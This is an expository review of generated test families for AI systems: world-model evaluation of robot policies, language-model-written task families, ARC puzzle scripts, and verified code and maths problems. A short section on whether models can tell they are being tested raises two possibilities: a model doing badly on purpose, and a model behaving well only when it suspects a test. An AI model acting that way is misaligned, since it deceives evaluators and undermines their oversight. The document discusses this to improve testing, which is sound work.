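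The researchers checked the predictions by rebuilding the edited scenes with real objects, as closely as they could, and running five versions of the policy in them. An image editor can change more than the tester asked for, so the real and generated scenes may have differed in small ways.

For the version that did best in ordinary scenes, the system predicted that distractors would matter least, a new background would matter more, and a new object would matter most. The results of the real trials broadly matched these predictions, with an MMRV of 0.06 and a correlation of 0.86 across the four attributes, but the predicted success rates were again too low.

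With only four attributes, a positive correlation this strong would turn up by chance about 7 per cent of the time even if predicted and real success were unrelated. An MMRV of 0.06 also allows a noticeable mistake, since swapping two attributes whose real success rates differ by 12 points would produce it. The result supports using the system to find the most damaging kind of change, but it is weaker evidence that the system gets the exact order right.

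The videos also suggested why new objects were so hard. In many of the failures with these objects, the policy ignored the instruction and went for a more familiar object. For example, when told to put the pink brush in the bowl, the robot reached for the banana. A developer who knew only the success rate might have blamed the robot's grip and collected the wrong training data.

The system also predicted how the five versions would compare, especially when the background or a distractor changed. The versions were harder to tell apart when tested with new objects, because they all did badly. Easier new objects might have been more informative.

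### Scenes too dangerous to stage

A world model can test a robot next to a person's hand without risk to the person. The researchers generated scenes that each contained a hazard, then used the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro to select the useful ones. It kept a scene only if the danger depended on both the picture and the request. Each scene also had to include some ambiguity, such as a request for "the bottle" when one of several bottles was unsafe to handle, or a person within the robot's reach. These criteria excluded plainly dangerous requests, because a filter could reject those without running the policy.

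In one generated video, a robot told to grab a red block quickly touched a human hand with its gripper as it reached for the block. In another, the robot closed a laptop while scissors were still lying on it, which could have broken the screen. When the researchers staged both scenes with props, the real robot behaved in the same unsafe way.

These examples show that the method can find real hazards, but not how many of its warnings are false or how many hazards it misses. Missed hazards are the more serious error, and a tester who stages only the scenes that looked dangerous in the video won't find them.

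### Objects that appear from nowhere

The generated video is least reliable when the robot touches objects, especially small ones. In one episode, a new object appeared on the table while the gripper was handling another. A person scoring the video may have to decide whether the robot completed its task even though the video shows physically impossible events.

Video length also limits these tests. The episodes lasted eight seconds, and the researchers describe consistent video of a minute or more as an unsolved problem. Ma and colleagues measured how video gets worse over 40 seconds by calculating a distance between generated and real images, where lower is better. For one model, the distance rose from 220 in the first eight seconds to 317 in the last eight. Adding a memory that kept the first frame and a summary of earlier ones reduced these figures to 41 and 122. The video was much better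 but still got worse over time.

The DeepMind researchers also relied on people to score every video, which limits how many tests anyone can run. Ma and colleagues trained a vision-language model to score videos from 0 to 3. It gave the same score as people for 88 per cent of more than 5,000 videos. Agreement corrected for chance was lower, at 0.73 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

### A noisy policy that looked better than it was

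The Veo system underrated the robot policies it tested, but a world model can also overrate them. *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model* (Quevedo, Liang and Yang, 2025), the first version of a project later called WorldGym, reports both errors in one system. The researchers trained a diffusion model on codes from a VAE, using data that included OpenVLA's own attempts at the test tasks. Because this data covered OpenVLA's normal movements, the researchers added random noise to OpenVLA's actions to produce unfamiliar ones.

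The table compares success in the world model with success in LIBERO, a conventional robot simulator used as the ground truth. The comparison involved no real robots.

| Tasks | Noise added to actions | Success in LIBERO | Success in the world model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | None | 91% | 69% |
| Object | None | 72% | 56% |
| Goal | None | 56% | 28% |
| Long | None | 47% | 16% |
| All four | 0.1 | 9% | 50% |
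| All four | 0.2 | 6% | 28% |
| All four | 0.5 | 0% | 12% |

Without noise, the world model underrated the policy on every set of tasks, but it overrated the policy at every noise level. Quevedo and colleagues point out that it still ranked the three noise levels in the right order, as it did the four sets of tasks.

The rankings no longer match when the two groups are combined. Averaged over the four sets of tasks, the policy without noise succeeded 66 per cent of the time in LIBERO and 42 per cent in the world model. The policy with the least noise succeeded 9 per cent of the time in LIBERO and 50 per cent in the world model. A developer choosing between them on the world model's results would have picked the one that almost always failed in LIBERO. The standard errors are as large as 16 points, so another set of runs might rank these two correctly, but the 57-point gap in LIBERO did not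 appear in the world model's results.

*WorldGym* (Quevedo, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), the published version of the project, compares policies' success rates in the world model with their success rates on real robots. It reports that the two correlated highly, and that policies differing in version, size or amount of training ranked in the same order in both. Realistic contact with objects was still difficult to generate.

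### Why the order can be right when the rates are wrong

A simple model explains both the good rankings and the bad ones. Let s be a policy's real success rate. Suppose that the generated video turns a fraction m of the real successes into failures, perhaps because an object vanishes from the gripper. Suppose it also turns a fraction h of the real failures into successes, perhaps because a missed object jumps into the gripper. The predicted success rate is then

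P = s(1 − m) + (1 − s)h = h + (1 − m − h)s

If m and h are the same for every policy and add up to less than 1, P rises with s, so the policies are ranked correctly even when the predicted rates are wrong. With m = 0.40 and h = 0.05, policies with true success rates of 80 and 60 per cent get predicted rates of 49 and 38 per cent. The gap shrinks from 20 points to 11, and a tester would need about four times as many trials to detect it. Generated trials are easy enough to run that this may be acceptable.

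The ranking can be wrong when the errors differ between policies. Suppose a clumsy policy really succeeds 50 per cent of the time, but its odd movements cause errors in the world model that raise h to 0.30. Its predicted rate is then 45 per cent, which puts it above the policy that really succeeds 60 per cent of the time. Running more generated trials would only make the tester more confident in the wrong ranking.

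This is probably why world models compare versions of one policy well, since those versions tend to move and fail in similar ways. The survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) warns that a simulator tuned on familiar policies may misrank a policy that reaches new situations or exploits a flaw in the simulator. Good agreement on eight versions of Gemini Robotics On-Device is therefore limited evidence that a world model can accurately evaluate a policy of a different design.

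The video model's settings can also change how robot policies rank. *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026) compares five world models on 17 WorldGym tasks. Diffusion models run faster with fewer denoising steps. But with only two steps, the robot policy Octo ranked above OpenVLA in world models whose latent codes were designed only for reconstructing images, although OpenVLA does better on real robots. The order stayed correct in two world models whose codes were designed to capture change over time. A tester who speeds up a world model should therefore repeat the comparison with real robots.

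### The same failure, or only the same score

Two tests can give the same success rate even if different attempts fail in each. *SC3-Eval* (Tseng, Hussein and colleagues, 2026) checked for this by running seven versions of a policy called π0.5 both on the robot and in the world model. Four versions cleared a table by putting utensils in one bin and rubbish in another. The other three did the task with the bins swapped, which the world model had not seen in training. Each version ran from 36 or 37 starting positions in both settings, and the people who scored the videos were not told which were real.

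Across all seven versions, the correlation was 0.929 and the MMRV was 0.119. The world model did better on the familiar task (correlation 0.984, MMRV 0.022) than with the bins swapped (0.870 and 0.171). On the swapped task, its MMRV was only slightly better than the best competing model's 0.179.

The correlation is less impressive than it looks, because it doesn't depend only on differences between policies. The scorers judged separately whether the robot followed the instruction, lifted the object and placed it correctly, so each version contributed three points to the correlation. The average success rates on these steps were 80, 50 and 23 per cent on the real robot. A simulator that predicted exactly those three averages for every version would have a correlation of 0.76, even though its predictions would be the same for every policy.

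Comparing individual failures provides stronger evidence. Tseng and colleagues sorted each attempt by the first thing that went wrong, then checked whether the generated attempt from the same starting position ended the same way. Their world model matched the real outcome more often than three competing models for successful attempts and for every type of failure. This makes the model more useful to a developer who wants to know what to fix.

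The system also stops a test when the generated video no longer follows the robot's commands. The network that generates video from the commands can work in reverse and estimate the commands from the video. The test ends if these estimates differ too much from the actual commands. Without this check, the correlation fell from 0.929 to 0.871 and the MMRV rose from 0.119 to 0.151. The check cannot catch every error, since an arm can move exactly as commanded while the object it is holding disappears.

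Tseng and colleagues tested only episodes of up to 20 seconds and expect the video to drift in much longer ones. Generating the video is also slower than running a conventional simulator, taking 2.3 seconds of computing for each short stretch.

### Missed grasps that turn into successes

Ma and colleagues studied what makes a world model good for testing robots. They took 324,000 segments of generated video from entries to a public competition, joined them into full episodes and had people score how well each episode matched the real outcome. Some common measures of video quality correlated negatively with these scores. Background stability, for example, had a correlation of −0.45. A video in which nothing moves has a perfectly stable background but can't be used to test a robot.

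The researchers then ran policies in closed loop on four tasks, including putting a banana in a basket and folding paper boxes. The competition models often predicted too much success, because their videos looked plausible even when the robot had acted badly. The researchers' own model, GigaWorld-1, predicted success rates closer to the real ones. They still list *optimistic bias*, the tendency to show success where a real robot would fail, as a problem when the outcome depends on contact. For example, a gripper that misses a cup by a few millimetres can't lift it, but looks much like one that has caught it.

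Optimistic bias does most harm to comparisons when it favours weak policies, which fail more often and so give the world model more failures to turn into successes. *GroundedDream* (2026) reports this pattern for two world models, which overrated the weaker versions of a policy most and so narrowed the gaps between versions. *DreamTrue* (2026) gives a line fitted to the results of a baseline world model:

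predicted success = 0.919 × true success + 0.087

By this line, a policy with a true success rate of 10 per cent would appear to succeed about 18 per cent of the time, and one with a true rate of 90 per cent would appear to succeed about 91 per cent of the time. The baseline often showed the robot completing a task after a failed grasp. DreamTrue's model reduced the average error in success rates from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points, although the true outcomes came from a simulator, not real robots.

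One likely cause is the training data. Robot datasets consist largely of successful demonstrations, so a world model may get few examples of what happens after a gripper misses. Mei and colleagues describe several systems that add recordings of failures to training, so that the model does not learn to predict success every time. *ProWorld* (2026) adds failed attempts from a detailed simulator. In closed-loop tests of three policies on four tasks, success rates in ProWorld correlated at 0.95 with those on real robots. Some of that agreement may come from differences in difficulty between the tasks.

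*Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) also trains a world model on failures and reports even closer agreement. For six general-purpose policies, each with 90 real sessions, the correlation was 0.983 and the MMRV was 0.002. This test was easier in one respect, because the world model received the first image and the whole sequence of actions from each session. The policies never responded to generated images, so an error in the video could not change what the robot did next. A developer with a new policy and no real sessions would need the closed-loop version.

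## Task families written by language models

VAEs and GANs are a poor fit for text, code and puzzles because these consist of separate symbols that have to follow exact rules. A patch of wall in a generated kitchen still looks like a wall if its shade is slightly wrong, but a programming problem that says "greater than" instead of "at least" is a different problem with a different answer.

A GAN can learn to generate images because the discriminator's score shows how to adjust each pixel slightly. Words are discrete, so a GAN that generates text loses this guidance unless its designer works around the problem. A VAE can learn to encode sentences, but a small step in its latent space may still swap one word and change the answer. Both models also struggle with exact rules, because an output that breaks one, such as a sum with one wrong digit or a Zelda level with one key too many, can look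 almost right.

A language model can replace the VAE or GAN as the generator, taking a written prompt instead of a latent code. Alternatively, a language model or a person can write a script that generates cases and computes their answers. Both approaches can also produce new rules and goals, which a generator trained on pictures of digits cannot.

### One model sets tasks for another

In *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*, Lu, Hu and Clune (2025) had one model, the *scientist*, write task families to test another, the *subject*. In their main experiment, OpenAI's GPT-4o served as both.

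Each family is a piece of Python code that contains several tasks, the instructions for the subject and a way of scoring the answers. One trivial family asks the subject to repeat a greeting exactly. Its tasks use different greetings, and the code checks for an exact match. Where a task has no single right answer, GPT-4o acts as the judge. The search repeats these steps:

1. The scientist looks at a random sample of families from an archive, which starts with a few trivial ones.
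2. It proposes a new family, writes the code and checks it for errors. It also sees how easily the subject solves the tasks, and adjusts their difficulty.
3. It compares the proposal with the most similar families in the archive and discards it unless it is new in an interesting way.
4. The subject attempts the tasks several times. The archive records a capability if the subject consistently succeeds, or a failure if it consistently fails.

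The archive has much the same role as in the search for Overcooked kitchens, but the scientist decides what counts as new, so nobody has to choose measures of behaviour in advance.

After 5,000 rounds, the archive held 1,330 new tasks in 25 groups, including Sudoku, debugging and legal interpretation. Each task cost about ten cents. GPT-4o solved a logic riddle with 17 clues but got a sequence of three arithmetic operations wrong. The search was still finding new tasks at the end, when about a fifth of the proposals passed the novelty filter.

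Lu and colleagues then asked human reviewers to check the tasks and the automatic scoring. The reviewers judged 92.2 per cent of the tasks clear and valid. The automatic scores agreed with the reviewers' scores at an F1 of 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement. For every 86 answers that both the scorer and the reviewers accepted, there were about 28 that only one of them accepted. The scorer was slightly too generous, and agreement was lower on very difficult tasks, where a tester would most like to rely on the scorer.

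Two of the published examples may also be flawed. One task told GPT-4o to reverse the words of a sentence, capitalise each word and then replace "dog" with "cat". GPT-4o left "Dog" in place, and the paper presents this as a failure to follow simple instructions. But the second step had already capitalised the word, so a program that replaced only exact matches would have left it too. The other example is presented as a success at working out a solid from three views. If the front view shows a square with sides of 4 units below a triangle 3 units high, the object is 7 units tall, but the side view gives a height of 5, so the task may have no correct answer.

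Because results steer the search, each subject gets different tasks. When Lu and colleagues ran a new search with the smaller Llama 3 8B as the subject, the scientist adapted to its level and found 1,395 new tasks, including a simple matrix rotation that Llama got wrong. To compare the two subjects on the same tasks, they ran Llama 3 8B on the 1,330 tasks written for GPT-4o. It did much worse than GPT-4o on tasks with several steps, but the gap was smaller in creative writing. However, the search had tailored these tasks to GPT-4o.

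### Grid puzzles that keep their rule

Scripts give a tester tighter control over what changes. *ARC-TGI* (Lehmann, Khushbakht and colleagues, 2026) presents 461 scripts that turn individual grid puzzles into families. Most of the puzzles come from Chollet's Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1, and its successor. Language models drafted many of the scripts, and people spent 14 months refining them.

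In one family, the input grid contains separate horizontal bars, and the solver has to join them into a stack. Within a puzzle, the stack is always at the top or always at the bottom, and the bars always line up on the left or always on the right. The number of bars, their lengths and their colours vary from grid to grid. The original puzzle always stacks the bars at the bottom right, but the script can make puzzles with any of the four combinations, so a solver has to infer from the worked examples which one applies.

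The examples therefore have to contain enough information to identify the rule. If every bar had the same length, lining up the left ends would produce the same stack as lining up the right ends, and a solver might not be able to tell which was intended. Each script draws new grids until the whole set meets conditions its author wrote. In another family, the rule treats 3-by-3 and 5-by-5 objects differently, so the worked examples must include at least one of each. The scripts can also reject puzzles whose test grid contains a colour that doesn't appear in the examples, or whose answer is the same as the input grid. Finally, the software applies the rule again to every input and checks that the result matches the stored answer.

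These conditions catch only the ambiguities that an author foresaw. *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (Nguyen and Trinh, 2026) describes a more systematic check, used to make training data. Each puzzle has five example pairs of grids and one test pair. A program compares the intended rule with up to eight similar rules and with every rule that differs from it in one component. It keeps the puzzle only if each alternative gets at least two of the six pairs wrong, so that each fails on at least one example whichever pair is the test. Twelve shortcut solvers, such as one that always gives the same output, must also fail.

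About 71 per cent of the rules they tried produced an acceptable puzzle. The check covers only rival rules that the researchers' programming language can express, so a person might still see a different pattern. Their work also shows that counting scripts can exaggerate variety. Of 89,600 candidate rules, all with different code, about 39 per cent duplicated the behaviour of another rule, exactly or after a rotation or reflection.

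Human review remains useful even when a program assembles puzzles from tested parts. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) generated puzzles by combining a layout of objects, a way of selecting some of them and an action to perform on the selection. They reviewed the resulting 1,600 puzzles by hand and corrected the 6.2 per cent that had inconsistent rules or ambiguous examples.

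The extended benchmark had ten test grids per puzzle, compared with three in the original. The best openly available model tested got 63.5 per cent of the grids right, but every model got all ten right on fewer than 24 per cent of the puzzles. If a model had a 63.5 per cent chance on every grid, it would get all ten right only about 1 per cent of the time. Success therefore depended heavily on the puzzle, and on many puzzles a model got only some of the grids right. With a single test grid, a tester could easily mistake one of these for a puzzle the model had mastered.

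### New instances, larger grids and original puzzles

Lehmann and colleagues found the same pattern when they drew 50 puzzles from each of 200 families. The language model Qwen3-30B solved at least one puzzle in 148 families, but more than half in only 35 and more than 80 per cent in 16. It scored 21 per cent overall, compared with 50 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

In *A Systematic Study of Small Language Models on Abstract Reasoning Tasks*, Nishat, Lehmann and colleagues (2026) trained three small models on these families and measured how far the training carried over. The table gives the percentage of puzzles solved. Small grids are at most 15 by 15 cells, and large ones are bigger than 16 by 16.

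| Training | Test | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen1.5-MoE | T5Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated puzzles | New instances from the same families | 54.4 | 32.8 | 21.1 |
| Generated puzzles | Original ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles | 3.5 | 2.75 | 2.0 |
| Small grids | Small grids | 68.5 | 53.1 | 64.4 |
| Small grids | Large grids | 24.3 | 12.7 | 5.9 |
| Large grids | Large grids | 65.0 | 42.4 | 33.9 |
| Large grids | Small grids | 51.4 | 36.4 | 45.0 |

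After training on small grids, all three models lost at least 40 points on large ones, which suggests that they had not learned a rule that they could apply to grids of any size. Training on large grids transferred much better. Large grids also make for much longer text, so the models may have struggled with length as well as with the rule.

All three models scored lower still on the original puzzles, even though that row reports the best score from any saved version of each model. Most of these puzzles have rules that the training families did not cover, but they also come from a different source and may be harder. Scores on new families from the same collection of scripts would have isolated the effect of a new rule, but Nishat and colleagues did not report any.

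Transfer was better, though still poor, for two larger models in Lehmann and colleagues' study. After training on generated puzzles, Phi-4 solved 16 per cent of new instances and about 8 per cent of the original evaluation puzzles, while Llama 3.1 8B solved 17 per cent and about 5 per cent. Both models improved more on the evaluation set after training on generated puzzles than after training on the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. Still, training on a family raises scores on that family far more than on new rules.

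### Using solvers and simulators to check answers

A language model that invents a programming problem may not be able to supply the right answer, whereas a script that applies a known rule can record the answer as it goes. *UniCode* (Zheng, Lin and colleagues, 2025) finds the answers by having models write slow but simple programs as well as fast ones.

An example problem is to find the longest increasing subsequence of a list, which is the longest rising sequence that can be left after deleting some of its numbers. For a list of ten numbers, a program can try all 1,024 ways of keeping or deleting each one. This brute-force method is hard to get wrong, but it would take far too long on a list of 100,000 numbers. Zheng and colleagues therefore used brute force on small inputs and kept only the fast programs that gave the same answers. On large inputs, they used the majority answer from the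 remaining programs. If there was no majority, another language model chose between the two most common answers or discarded the input.

Test cases made this way were correct 94.5 per cent of the time on an existing collection of problems with known answers. Experts reviewed 113 of the generated problems and judged 98.2 per cent valid. Zheng and colleagues also examined 115 problems that no model had solved and found nine (about 8 per cent) faulty. Faults were thus several times more common among the problems that looked hardest, just as wrong labels were more common among images that seemed to fool a classifier. *AutoCode* (2025) reports similar accuracy for contest problems written by language models, with 94 per cent correct among those that passed its automatic checks.

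Other kinds of task need other tools, and ICLR Blogposts' *The Illusion of Mastery* describes two examples. KUMO, which generates deduction games, uses a logic solver to make sure that the player can deduce the truth in every game. MCU writes tasks for the video game Minecraft and runs the set-up commands in the game. If a command refers to a creature that doesn't exist, the game returns an error and the language model revises the task. Running the commands shows that the starting scene is possible, but not that the player can reach the goal from it.

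A solver can also correctly solve a different problem from the one in the text. For example, the code may look for a strictly rising subsequence while the text allows equal neighbours. Zhang, Chen and Yang (2024), in *DARG*, check for such mismatches. They represent a school maths problem as a graph of numbers and operations, change the graph and calculate the new answer from it. One language model turns the graph into a story. Another sees only the story, and writes and runs code to solve it. The problem is kept if the code's answer matches the one calculated from the graph. An ambiguous story can still pass if both models interpret it in the same way.

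### Changing the story and changing the structure

With answers under control, a tester can ask which changes make a system fail. Zheng and colleagues started from 2023 and early 2024 programming problems on which models had done well, and changed them in five ways:

- *Story*: the longest increasing subsequence becomes the longest period of growth in a share price.
- *Rule*: the subsequence may now include equal numbers.
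- *Scale*: the list becomes so long that a simple method is too slow.
- *Sequence*: the solution has to chain several steps, such as finding a rise followed by a fall.
- *Fusion*: one problem combines ideas that seldom appear together.

In UniCode's tests, some models did about as well when only a problem's story changed, but all did much worse when its structure changed. Chaining steps and combining ideas caused the largest drops. The reasoning model o4-mini did worst on scale, where its performance fell by 37 per cent. Across models, the average drop on the changed problems was 31.2 per cent. *The Illusion of Mastery* calls variation in wording a solved problem for advanced models, and UniCode's results support that for some of the models it tested.

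Zheng and colleagues argue that the models had memorised solutions to the original problems. Some of the errors fit this explanation well. One original problem was to find the subset with the largest product in a list of up to 13 numbers, which is short enough to try every subset. The new version was to choose a fixed number of elements from a list of up to 200. Some models still tried every combination, although there are about 9 × 10^58 ways to choose 100 numbers from 200.

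But the changed problems are often harder as well as less familiar. A person who had never seen the originals would probably also find a problem that combines two ideas harder than one with a single idea. The researchers also chose originals on which models had done well, so some decline was likely on almost any new set. When they changed the problems a second time, performance fell by a further 7.9 per cent on average. They took this smaller drop as a sign that the first change had removed most of the benefit of memorising the originals, but choosing easy originals would produce the same pattern. Small changes to the rule are better evidence, since allowing equal numbers makes the problem hardly any harder.

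DARG provides older evidence, but only about changes to structure, because it has no condition in which only the story changes. Fifteen models from 2024 attempted school maths problems with larger numbers, longer chains of steps or more branches, and their accuracy generally fell with each kind of change. Claude 3 Opus solved 95 per cent of the original problems, but its performance fell by 54.2 per cent when the chains grew by four steps.

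Occasional random errors would not explain a drop that large. If they were the only reason a model solved 95 per cent of four-step problems rather than all of them, it should solve about 0.95 × 0.95, or 90 per cent, of eight-step problems. Something about longer problems must have made each step less reliable, or made the model more likely to choose the wrong steps. In a sample of GPT-4 Turbo's errors, faulty reasoning was more common on longer and wider problems, and faulty arithmetic was more common on problems with larger numbers.

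### Recent models on fixed and regenerated puzzles

*PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) examines whether newer models, which solve most of the puzzles in ARC-AGI-1, can still solve them when the grids change. The study tested five models on the benchmark's 400 public training puzzles, which the models had probably trained on. In the standard format, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 solved 84 to 89 per cent, Kimi K2.5 solved 63.4 per cent, and MiniMax M2.5 solved 72.9 per cent.

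For each puzzle, the researchers then used scripts to make new grids and gave the models five more tasks: write a program for the rule, identify which of five pairs of grids followed it, invent a new pair, repair a faulty pair, and work backwards from an output to a possible input. The models did all five correctly for only 21 to 58 per cent of the puzzles.

This gap of 25 to 52 points is between different kinds of question, so it does not measure the effect of new grids. A closer measure comes from 20 puzzles on which GPT-5.4 had passed all five tests. When the researchers drew ten new sets of tests for each puzzle, the model passed every test in a set 70 per cent of the time on average, and it failed at least once on 15 of the puzzles.

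Much of that variation seems to be chance. In a related experiment, Beger and colleagues repeated the tests with the same random seed, and GPT-5.4 failed at least one of the five in 25.5 per cent of trials, compared with 30 per cent with new grids. The model wrote a new program each time only in the repeats, so the two experiments are not fully comparable, but a large effect of new grids seems unlikely. Testing the programs on up to 10,000 extra grids never changed whether a program passed or failed. These results cover only one model and 20 puzzles, and newer models may differ, but there is little sign that success depended on the published grids.

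Changing the question had a clearer effect. Some of the drop is arithmetic, since a model that passed each of five unrelated tests 90 per cent of the time would pass all five only 59 per cent of the time. But the models also failed to apply rules they had written correctly. When a model wrote a correct program but got another test wrong, its wrong answer agreed with its own program only 21.1 per cent of the time.

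The models' ranking also changed. Kimi K2.5 was the weakest in the standard format but passed all five tests on 38.6 per cent of puzzles, about the same as Claude Opus 4.6 and nearly twice as many as MiniMax M2.5.

The models did much worse still on 50 puzzles with new rules that the researchers made by hand. Each model passed all five tests on 1 to 8 per cent of these puzzles. The researchers believe that the puzzles are harder than those in ARC-AGI-1, so the result doesn't show how much of the earlier success came from familiarity.

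A script can also lower scores unfairly by varying a puzzle too much. In one original puzzle, every grid is 3 by 3 and the position of a grey cell determines the colour of its row. One existing script extends this to wider grids by dividing each row into three regions. That rule is consistent with the examples, but a solver has no reason to guess it. When Beger and colleagues tested the models' programs on grids from this broader collection of scripts, about 3 per cent passed. For their main results, they therefore used scripts that stay close to the original examples.

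### Can a model tell that it is being tested?

A model that recognises an artificial task as a test might behave differently than it does in use. For a puzzle, this matters only if the model has a reason to do badly, because knowing that the puzzle is a test does not reveal the answer. It matters more in tests of honesty or safety, where a model might behave well only when it suspects it is being tested.

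Generating varied tasks does not necessarily make them harder to recognise. An ARC-TGI script changes the colours and positions but keeps the format, so each new puzzle is still recognisably an ARC puzzle. Language models also tend to reuse phrasing. For example, GPT-4o began both a task about solid shapes and a task about editing a sentence with the words "Your task is to". Zheng and colleagues are similarly concerned that future models may learn the typical patterns of UniCode's changes.

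To make a model less likely to recognise a task as a test, a tester would have to vary the clues, such as phrasing, length and the amount of irrelevant detail. The tester could check whether this worked by mixing generated tasks with real requests and asking the model to tell them apart. Automated Capability Discovery, ARC-TGI and UniCode all score whether answers are correct, but those scores do not measure how often the models recognised the tasks as tests.

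### The author's blind spots

The tasks a language model writes cover only a limited range of situations. If the system under test is the same model or a similar one, the situations left out may be the ones it handles badly, and the tests will then miss weaknesses that nobody expects.

In Lu and colleagues' study, GPT-4o missed many tasks that another model could write. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet replaced it as the scientist, with GPT-4o still as the subject, Claude found 2,873 new tasks in 46 groups, compared with GPT-4o's 1,330 in 25. Claude's tasks covered most of the same areas, but also unusual ones such as languages for imaginary species. Lu and colleagues suggest using several scientists together. This should help, but models that learned from similar text may still miss some of the same tasks.

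The objection is weaker when it concerns difficulty. GPT-4o wrote tasks that it then failed, so a model can set tasks it cannot solve, provided that code or a solver can check the answers. Favouritism may also be a smaller problem than it seems, because Zheng and colleagues found that the ranking of models stayed the same when a different model wrote the problems. However, a set of problems can rank models consistently and still leave out whole areas.

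Testers can also use a search program instead of a language model to choose tasks. Nguyen and Trinh's program searched through combinations of components, and no language model wrote or selected any of the rules. Such a search will try combinations that no author would think of, but it is limited to the components people gave it. *The Illusion of Mastery* likewise argues that generated tests in general still depend on experts to choose what varies.

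Human mistakes may be a useful source of harder cases. Beger and colleagues asked models to spot wrong answers to their 50 new puzzles. Some of these answers came from people and others from programs that the researchers had deliberately damaged. The models accepted 47 to 71 per cent of the human errors as correct, but at most 23 per cent of those from damaged programs. The human errors included mistakes from real attempts and mistakes that a puzzle's author had designed. Many followed a plausible but wrong reading of the rule, which is hard to produce by deleting a line of code.

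## What performance on a generated family reveals

Running a system on a generated family shows the tester which tasks it passes and fails, but not the rule that produced those results. Different rules produce different patterns of results across the attributes, so the tester can work backwards from the pattern to a likely rule. But faults in the family can produce the same patterns.

| Pattern | Natural reading | Rival explanations |
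|---|---|---|
| Steady success | The rule doesn't depend on the attributes that varied | The attribute that matters never varied, or a filter removed the hard cases |
| A drop tied to an attribute that should not matter | The system uses a shortcut rule | The generator changed something else too, or made the recorded answer wrong |
| A decline that grows with distance from the training data | The system relies on likeness to familiar cases | Distant cases are also harder, or less often valid |
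| An equal drop everywhere | The system has a general weakness | Generator artefacts, harder cases overall, or a constant share of faulty cases |

If a search for failures chose the cases, that alone lowers the score, whatever the pattern.

### When the system passes everything

Consistent success across a generated family shows only that a system can handle changes in the attributes that varied. For example, a CoinRun agent that always runs right would pass any number of new levels as long as the coin stayed at the right-hand end.

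A filter can also make a system look more robust than it is. In *CNS-Bench*, Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues (2025) used a diffusion model to add changes such as snow to images in small steps, then compared two filters for removing images that no longer showed the right object. Both removed about 90 per cent of the bad images, but the one based on CLIP also removed 36 per cent of the good ones, compared with 12 per cent for the researchers' own filter. The CLIP filter removed more of the hard images, so a classifier's accuracy fell less on the remaining images than on images that people had checked.

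Even a perfect score on a sound family leaves room for failures. If a system fails on a share f of the family, the chance that n independent random cases include no failure is (1 − f)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that a perfect score leaves plausible, set this chance to 5 per cent:

(1 − f)ⁿ = 0.05, so f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

For 1,000 cases, f is about 0.3 per cent, the bound used for the racetracks. A system with a higher failure rate would have had less than a 5 per cent chance of a perfect score, and in this sense the tester can be 95 per cent confident that the rate is no higher. A system with a failure rate of 0.3 per cent would fail, on average, 3,000 times in a million uses.

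The bound holds only if the cases are independent. Suppose a tester makes the 1,000 cases by editing 20 photographs in 50 ways each, and all versions of a photograph tend to pass or fail together. The test is then closer to 20 independent cases than to 1,000, and the bound rises to about 14 per cent.

The bound also holds only for the distribution the cases came from. ICLR Blogposts cites a Waymo collection of unusual scenes that occur in less than 0.03 per cent of daily driving. If a generator produced such scenes at a rate of 0.03 per cent, a random sample of 1,000 would contain none 74 per cent of the time. A car that mishandled every one of them would therefore usually get a perfect score. The tester can generate a larger share of these scenes, but the bound then applies to the new mixture and not to ordinary driving.

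### When an irrelevant attribute matters

*LANCE* (Prabhu, Yenamandra and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that captions a photograph, uses a language model to change one aspect of the caption, and edits the photograph to match. In one test, the classifier ResNet-50 recognised a dog sled pulled by huskies but not the same scene with schnauzers. The breed has no bearing on whether the picture shows a sled, so the result suggests that the classifier had learned to use breed to identify dog sleds.

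The edit may change more of the image than the new caption calls for. When the method turned a woman into a lifeguard, it also made the person muscular and altered their apparent gender. When it turned a typewriter into a stapler, it removed the space bar that the classifier was supposed to recognise.

One control is to pass the original images through the generator unchanged and measure the drop in accuracy. The table gives the percentage of images that each of four classifiers got right in this control and in three other conditions.

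| Test images | ResNet-50 | ViT-B | ConvNeXt | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 79.9 | 85.4 | 85.4 | 56.3 |
| Passed through the generator unchanged | 79.9 | 85.4 | 85.2 | 55.9 |
| Edited after a random change of word | 78.8 | 81.9 | 85.8 | 50.1 |
| Edited after a change to one chosen aspect | 74.0 | 79.0 | 81.2 | 48.3 |

No classifier lost more than 0.4 points on images that were encoded and decoded without edits, so that process alone did little harm. But reproducing a photograph is easier than editing it, so this control can't rule out artefacts from larger changes. The random edits are a better check for such artefacts because they moved the test set almost as far from the originals as the chosen edits did. On a standard measure of the difference between two sets of images, the distance from the originals was 51.6 for the random edits, 55.4 for the chosen edits and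 13.6 for encoding and decoding alone.

ResNet-50 lost 1.0 point on the random edits and 5.8 on the chosen ones, so most of its drop seems to depend on what changed. CLIP lost 6.1 and 8.0 points, which suggests that almost any edit would cause most of its drop. All the photographs came from 15 ImageNet categories in which classifiers are known to rely on context, so other categories may show smaller drops.

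### Correcting for faulty cases

Prabhu and colleagues also asked 15 people about 50 of the edited images, and the original label was still plausible in 95 per cent of the judgements. The remaining 5 per cent is large enough to matter when the drops are only 4 to 8 points.

A simple calculation shows how much. Suppose a share e of the generated cases is faulty, and the system passes a share q of those, meaning that its answer matches the wrong recorded one. If its true performance on sound cases is p, the observed pass rate is

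observed = (1 − e)p + eq

Solving for p gives

p = (observed − eq) / (1 − e)

With an observed rate of 0.70, e = 0.10 and q = 0.20, true performance p is 0.68/0.90, or about 0.76. ICLR Blogposts suggests measuring q by running the system on a small set of cases already known to be faulty. Without that measurement, q could be anything from 0 to 1, and p would lie between 0.67 and 0.78.

The tester also has to estimate e from a random sample of all the cases, because faulty cases are overrepresented among the apparent failures. If people find 10 faulty cases in a sample of 100, the true share could plausibly be between about 5 and 18 per cent. With q still at 0.20, p could then be between 0.73 and 0.81.

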